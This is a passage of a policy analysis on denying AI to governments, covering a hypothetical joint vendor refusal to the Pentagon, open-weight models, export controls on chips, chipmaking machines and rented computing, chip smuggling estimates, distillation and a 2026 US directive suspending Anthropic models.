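A joint refusal might also have protected the companies from punishment. Hegseth could label one company a supply chain risk because others were ready to replace it. Labelling all four would have cut the military off from every leading American model.

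The companies would also have been asking for little. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the military used Claude much like a chatbot and had not connected it to anything that could fire a weapon. Accepting the limits would have required almost no change in how the Pentagon used Claude at the time. A buyer has less reason to fight a refusal that leaves it with nearly everything it wants, and the Pentagon signed with OpenAI even though OpenAI publicly claimed the same limits.

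### The case that it could not

Getting all four vendors to agree would have been difficult. Hegseth said the other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Even if the three rivals had decided independently and each had been 80% likely to stand with Anthropic, the chance of all three doing so would have been about half. American competition law would also have made an explicit agreement risky.

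The companies would then have had trouble checking on one another, which is the detection problem Stigler described. A complete withdrawal is easy to monitor, since any appearance of a vendor's models on Pentagon systems would break it, and both sides tend to announce new deals. But compliance with a shared limit on two uses depends on contract wording and on what happens inside classified networks. Biddle had to sue to see part of OpenAI's contract and still could not establish which version was final. Anthropic could not see how the military used its own model, let alone a rival's.

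No company could have punished a defector directly either. Employees and customers could have, but their backlash against OpenAI led it to revise its deal, not cancel it. A company with fewer critics among its staff and customers would have faced even less pressure.

The Pentagon's demand was also about who decides how the military uses AI. The Pentagon regarded one company's limits as interference in the chain of command, and it might have seen the same limits from four companies as a worse threat. In that case, it could have turned to the Defense Production Act. It is unclear whether the act can force a company to supply an AI model without restrictions, but the companies would have had to fight the order in court, perhaps while obeying it.

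### What open-weight models offer

The Pentagon could also have used open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies in November 2024. In August 2025 OpenAI released two models under an irrevocable licence that allows almost any use. Both companies can refuse to release better versions, but they cannot take back copies already downloaded.

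An open-weight model would also let the Pentagon act without a vendor's agreement. The Pentagon could run the model on its own computers, where its maker could not monitor its use, and retrain it to refuse fewer requests. Switching would still take time, because the model would need security approval and the Pentagon would need new workflows.

The best open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones by months, and many come from Chinese companies, whose models the Pentagon would be very unlikely to trust on a classified network. A joint refusal would therefore have left the Pentagon with somewhat weaker models. A model several months behind may be good enough for summarising reports or searching documents, which was much of what Claude did there, but the loss in quality would be larger for writing complex software or running teams of agents.

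Of the two disputed uses, the leading vendors have more power over surveillance, because large language models are good at sifting the records of millions of people. Autonomous weapons rely more on smaller, specialised software that steers a drone or recognises a target. Defence companies build much of this software themselves, so they could still make such weapons if all four AI companies refused to help.

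### A target that governs its suppliers

The Pentagon is part of the government that regulates, taxes and buys from the companies that might refuse it. In June 2026 that government also issued an export directive on Anthropic's models. The Pentagon could threaten a company's other customers and invoke laws that would compel the company to sell. The closest parallel is the American states that changed their laws to protect suppliers of execution drugs, but those states never tried to make Pfizer sell to them.

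The government is also subject to its own courts. Anthropic sued the Pentagon and won half of its case, and Lin's ruling removed the threat to its non-military business with contractors. If the full appeals court reverses the September decision, refusing will become less dangerous and a joint refusal more likely. If the decision stands, companies will know that the Pentagon can shut them out of military systems for insisting on their own limits.

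The four companies could probably have held out together for some months in early 2026, which might have been long enough to negotiate written limits. They would have been much less likely to keep the capability from the Pentagon for years, because their bargaining power came from a temporary shortage of alternatives, which the Pentagon has since spent most of a year ending.

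## Can states deny AI to another government?

The Pentagon could replace Claude within months because other companies were ready to sell it comparable models. A foreign government that loses access to American models can also look for another vendor or have its own companies train a model. To prevent that, states have to restrict what developers need for training: advanced chips, the machines that make them, and access to data centres that rent out chips. The United States has been trying to restrict China's access to these since October 2022.

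| Input | Main suppliers | States that restrict it | What China uses instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | One Dutch company for the most advanced kind; American and Japanese companies for most others | United States, Netherlands, Japan | Older foreign machines and a few of its own |
| Advanced chips | Nvidia, with factories in Taiwan and memory mostly from South Korea | United States, largely through its own law | Huawei's chips and smuggled ones |
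| Rented computing | Data centres in many countries | United States | Chips at home |
| Trained models | A few American companies, with Chinese ones some months behind | None on a standing basis | Its own models, partly trained on American ones' answers |

### Chipmaking machines

The hardest step in making an advanced chip is lithography, in which a machine uses light to print the circuit onto silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest features. It also dominates the market for the previous generation, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, where its only established rival is Nikon of Japan.

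The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China (Wilson Sonsini, *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls*, 2022). American toolmakers could then lose business to Dutch and Japanese competitors, so Washington pressed the Netherlands and Japan to impose similar restrictions. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced immersion machines that September.

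With three states, a supplier group is about as small as it can be. If each state independently refuses with probability 0.95, all three refuse 86 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for a group of 20. For EUV machines, one government's refusal has been enough to block sales.

China is trying to build its own EUV machine, but its prototype has yet to make a chip, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt EUV light source, while ASML's machines use several hundred watts. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts the Chinese source three to five years from mass production, and a light source is only one part of the machine.

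Progress on immersion DUV has been faster. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, did not expect China to produce these machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. By July a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun producing them, and ASML's shares fell more than 7 percent in a day, according to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). The first five went to chip factories for testing (DIGITIMES, *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation*, 2026).

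The forecast could still turn out right, because five machines on trial are not commercial production. James compares China's rate of five a year with ASML's 130. But the machines are useful, though a generation old. They can print 28-nanometre features in one exposure, and chipmakers can reach about 7 nanometres by exposing each layer several times, which is slower and spoils more chips.

China can also still buy many foreign DUV machines. ASML expects China to account for about 20 percent of its sales in 2026 (Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026)). The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, is meant to end sales of immersion machines to China and the servicing of those already there. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching controls (EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026)). If they did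 not, the United States would itself restrict their companies' equipment.

The ban on servicing could do more harm than the ban on sales, because lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts. Chinese factories would struggle to keep the machines they already own running, as Iran did with its American fighters after the United States stopped supplying parts.

The Dutch government has called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). In late November its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that he was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper that cites Bloomberg and Reuters, reports that they may consider countermeasures if it passes. The Netherlands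 has accepted the loss of EUV sales for years, so it is objecting to Washington making the decision, and perhaps to losing a much larger existing business.

### Advanced chips

Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train AI, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and an American company, Micron.

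To restrict chips, the United States has relied more on its own law than on agreement with other governments. Its rules cover many chips made abroad if American technology was used to design or produce them, so TSMC may need a US licence for a chip that never enters the United States. These rules apply directly to companies, whereas CoCom could veto only the sales that a member's government reported.

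But Washington has changed its mind about what China may buy:

| Date | US decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | More chips covered | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Limits on memory and more equipment; 140 organisations blacklisted | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing of chips and some AI models, never enforced | Tighter on paper |
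| April 2025 | Licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules | Tighter |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Looser |
| December 2025 | Sales of the more powerful H200 allowed | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for large-scale rental to Chinese companies | Tighter |

The stated aim of the December 2024 rules was to impair China's ability to make advanced chips for AI, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* recounts that a year later the US government let Nvidia sell China better chips than China could make.

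China restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 chip after the United States allowed sales again, presumably to guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia's chief executive said the company's share of the Chinese market had dropped to zero (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*). Nvidia had made 250,000 H200s for China before it reportedly moved some of that production capacity to newer chips for American buyers (Institute for Progress).

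Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022.

| Estimated output in 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
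| H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.6 | 3.9 |

Even this output depends on foreign parts. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips use foreign memory that was stockpiled or smuggled. Chinese buyers acquired around 13 million stacks of this memory in the last months of 2024, before American controls on it took effect, much as Russia had bought electronics before its invasion. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei also obtained roughly $500 million in chip wafers from TSMC through another company.

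### How many chips leak through?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The researchers added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left the lawful supply chain, discounted claims that might be false, and scaled the total up to account for undetected cases. For a second estimate, they multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each was likely to sell.

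The first method gave a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000. These are reassuringly close, but the 90 percent range for the combined estimate runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Much of that uncertainty comes from not knowing how much smuggling goes undetected. The researchers assumed that investigators had found about a quarter of all smuggling, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent.

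American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Super Micro diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company, most of them to China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Outsiders can trace only a tiny part of the diverted trade shipment by shipment. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from trade and company records, identified 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million.

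Smuggling and renting give China considerably more computing power than its lawful purchases do. Chinese companies own just over 5 percent of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which excludes smuggled and rented chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates China's share at about an eighth, or 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

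### Rented computing

A Chinese company can use chips without importing them by renting time on chips in Malaysia or Singapore over the internet, which until recently was generally legal. Far more companies can rent out chips than can make them, because anyone who owns a large data centre can rent it out.

On 19 November 2026 the United States began requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers data centres that take on such customers after receiving their chips (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs US export controls, says the rule aims to stop companies from avoiding the limits on chip shipments by renting computing power (BIS 2026).

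The rule counts computing power as "significant" above a total processing performance of 12 million. A chip's processing performance is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its score is about 15,800, and

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760.

A data centre can therefore rent Chinese companies about 760 H100s without a licence. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands. Splitting the training of a single large model across many sites would not avoid the limit, because the sites would have to be linked so as to work as one, and the rule adds together data centres linked in this way.

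The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which Washington considers likely places for diversion. US-headquartered companies are exempt from this requirement if their exports are reported monthly. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter licensing. Washington is relying on penalties rather than these countries' agreement, as it did with secondary sanctions on banks that dealt with Russia.

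Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, so it is too early to measure the effect. Moonshot, one of China's leading AI developers, expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign data centres. Its rival Z.AI had hoped to release a very large new model by the end of 2026, but the rule could delay it into 2027. Both accounts come from unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

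Early signs suggest that the owners of Asian data centres will comply. Some have approached American customers to replace Chinese ones. The rental price of one of Nvidia's best chips fell 7 percent in the weeks around the announcement, which may reflect the expected loss of Chinese demand. A supplier loses little by refusing a customer when another will pay nearly as much. The profit m in the supplier's calculation set out earlier is then only the difference between the two customers' prices.

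### Models and the answers they give

A government that wants to use AI models but not train them may not need much computing power. It can pay an American company for access to a model, or it can download an open-weight model, often a Chinese one, and run it on fewer chips than training would take. American restrictions on China therefore do little to stop a third country from using models that Chinese companies have already released.

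China's position depends on whether its companies can keep up. Their models may fall as much as nine months behind their competitors', according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). Slower releases would widen the gap. Suppose each new Chinese model matches what American companies had six months earlier. If a new model comes out every six months, China is 12 months behind just before each release. If one comes out every year, the gap reaches 18 months.

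Chinese companies have kept up partly through distillation, in which a developer sends a more capable model a great many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This costs much less than learning to produce such answers from scratch.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both been trying to stop Chinese AI firms from using their models. A source told The Business Times that Z.AI's new model is late partly because the two companies' safeguards have become more effective. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes a simultaneous crackdown by the US government on access to computing power and by American companies on the use of their models.

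Each vendor has a commercial reason to block distillation whatever the others do, since it gains nothing from helping a rival copy its product. This makes this kind of refusal more stable than most. But a developer that loses access to one leading model can turn to another, so the restriction depends on how well the least protected of them is secured against copying. Developers can also go through intermediaries, and a vendor may struggle to tell a developer copying its model from an ordinary company with many programming questions. Vendors cannot take back answers that a rival has already collected.

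Chinese companies are also trying to get better performance from smaller models. In November Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and said it matched models three or four times its size.

### Eighteen days without Fable

The United States briefly restricted AI models themselves in June 2026. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it announced the same day that it was switching both models off for everyone (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)).

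The government was reportedly worried that users could bypass Fable's safeguards and get help with cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the bypass it had seen let users find only minor software flaws, and that other public models, including one of OpenAI's, could find them too. Anthropic had an interest in playing the danger down, but if it was right, the order denied foreigners very little, because a comparable product was still on sale.

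On 26 June the Commerce Department let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos again. On 30 June it withdrew the order altogether (Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*), after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Access began to return on 1 July, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

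The order was legally new in several ways. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) also found no precedent for this kind of worldwide licence requirement, which covered every foreign person. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the government had often sent companies private letters restricting sales to particular customers, but never one this broad. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

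The episode shows that a supplier can withdraw a hosted model, which runs on computers the supplier controls, within hours. No customer anywhere could use Fable the day after Anthropic switched it off. Weapons sellers cannot do this after delivery. Iran was still flying American F-14s more than 40 years after the United States stopped supporting them.

However, the order cut off everyone, including American businesses and close allies, rather than targeting a particular government. Better identity checks on customers would allow a narrower order, though a determined government could still sign up through a front company. The order also gave every foreign government a reason to prefer a model it can download, even a somewhat weaker one, because Washington cannot switch it off. If many governments choose such models, cutting off hosted models will become less effective each time a state does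 it.

### Do the controls bind, or speed up substitutes?

The best evidence that the controls constrain China is the gap between Chinese and American chip production. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that Huawei's output would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027, even on very generous assumptions about how many chips Huawei could make. Huawei's manufacturer cannot get EUV machines, so it cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC does, and Nvidia's chips keep improving.

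China also pays more for computing power from its own chips. Nvidia's B300 costs roughly $40,000, and its rated speed is 6.75 times that of the best chip Huawei will make in 2026. Epoch AI assumes the Huawei chip will cost $20,000, so matching the speed of one B300 would take $135,000 worth of Huawei chips, plus extra electricity. The gap is much smaller for tasks limited by memory speed, where the two chips may offer about the same value for money.

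ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued the opposite in October, saying that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines. ASML would lose a good deal of money under the Act, but the argument is reasonable. A Chinese factory that can buy from ASML has little reason to risk an untested local machine. If it can't buy from ASML, the local maker gains customers and experience. Huawei now expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in a single year, in a market that Nvidia used to dominate.

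These views conflict less than they seem to, because one is about how much China can make now and the other is about how soon it will no longer need foreign suppliers. It is harder to say how much of China's effort the controls caused. Beijing had been subsidising chipmakers since at least 2014, and the United States had begun restricting sales to Huawei in 2019. China would have tried to replace Nvidia and ASML anyway, though probably with less urgency.

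Comparing different machines gives some evidence of whether denial works. China is furthest behind in EUV machines, which it has never been able to buy, but it still buys other machines that it can get. Huawei plans to make up for its less advanced transistors by stacking layers of circuits, and most of the machines that bond the layers fall outside the controls. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of such machines, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent by the fourth quarter. So far, denial has not produced a quick substitute for EUV machines. But they are among the most complicated products anyone makes, so China might be just as far behind in making them without the ban.

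Comparisons with Nvidia can also mislead, because a government needs enough computing power for its purposes, not a particular share of the world's. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 alone, 880,000 H100-equivalents, is more than xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025. Many Chinese companies have to share these chips, and the chips perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest. But the Chinese government can give its army and intelligence services priority.

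The controls have therefore probably held back Chinese companies much more than they have held back the Chinese state. A delay of several months matters when models improve as quickly as they did in 2026, but it may matter less to an army, which needs time to adopt any new model. The Pentagon took about seven months just to move from one American model to others.

### Proposals for an AI supplier group

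Several researchers have proposed arrangements more permanent than a series of American rules. Haydn Belfield, a British researcher, proposed a "Secure Chips Agreement" in 2025, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of advanced AI, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues studied nuclear, chemical, biological and export control agreements for lessons about AI. They stressed verification, incentives to join, enforcement and the ability to adapt to new technology.

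A group that controlled chips and chipmaking machines could start with a manageable five members: the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China is the difficulty because it is both the main target of the present controls and the only other country with a full range of chipmakers and leading AI developers.

If China stayed out, the group would resemble CoCom. Governments that the group refused could turn to Chinese suppliers, although China will have few chips to spare for the next few years. If China joined, the group would resemble the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which rival powers withheld a technology from everyone else. Washington and Beijing might both want to keep tools for major cyberattacks or biological weapons away from armed groups and unstable governments. But both would have to stop their own companies from publishing the most capable models, and China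 would be very unlikely to join a group that was also denying it chips. If the group made decisions by consensus, China could also block changes to the control list, as Russia has done in Wassenaar.

Chipmaking machines are easier to control than chips or AI models, because ASML makes only about 130 immersion DUV machines a year and has to install and service each one. Chips are harder to control because Nvidia alone ships millions, and models are the hardest because copying one costs almost nothing.

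The American rule of January 2025 controlled the trained parameters of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*), and it formally removed the control on models in November 2026.

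Any such threshold will become outdated, as the old limits on supercomputers did. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so a fixed threshold would soon miss dangerous models, and lowering it to include them would also cover many harmless ones. The rule also left out open-weight models, presumably because a licence does little to restrict access once anyone can download the model.

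**Verification.** Inspectors could count chips, much as the IAEA accounts for uranium. A count can reveal a discrepancy, but possibly long after the chips have gone. For example, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the rest went to China.

Regular inspections, or chips that report their own location, could give earlier warning, but neither would show what the chips are being used for. A data centre can switch from weather forecasts to training a banned model without moving any equipment, so inspectors would also need its records of who used the chips and for how long. Companies and governments would be reluctant to hand over these records.

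The Nuclear Suppliers Group and Wassenaar have no formal way to punish a member. An AI group could stop selling chips to a country that breaks the rules. In Belfield's scheme, a country that lost its certificate would lose its imports. This could work well against Malaysia or Brazil, which need American chips and make no chipmaking machines, but it would work badly against the Netherlands, because American chip companies and the Dutch company ASML need each other equally. Paying the Dutch for lost sales looks more promising than threatening them, as Drezner's work on coalitions would suggest.

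At present the members would give up relatively little by restricting sales to China. Demand for AI chips is so strong that some customers have offered TSMC and the main memory manufacturers twice the usual price for priority, according to the Institute for Progress. A company that refuses a Chinese order can usually sell the same capacity to someone else. If demand weakened, the company would lose revenue by refusing, and pressure to grant licences would grow.

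The United States would also have to keep to the policy itself. It allowed H200 sales to China in December 2025, and within a year Congress was considering a bill to make the Netherlands and Japan give up more of their own sales there. The Dutch government has watched Washington tighten, loosen and tighten its controls again, so it has good reason to doubt that Nvidia would also give up sales if ASML did.
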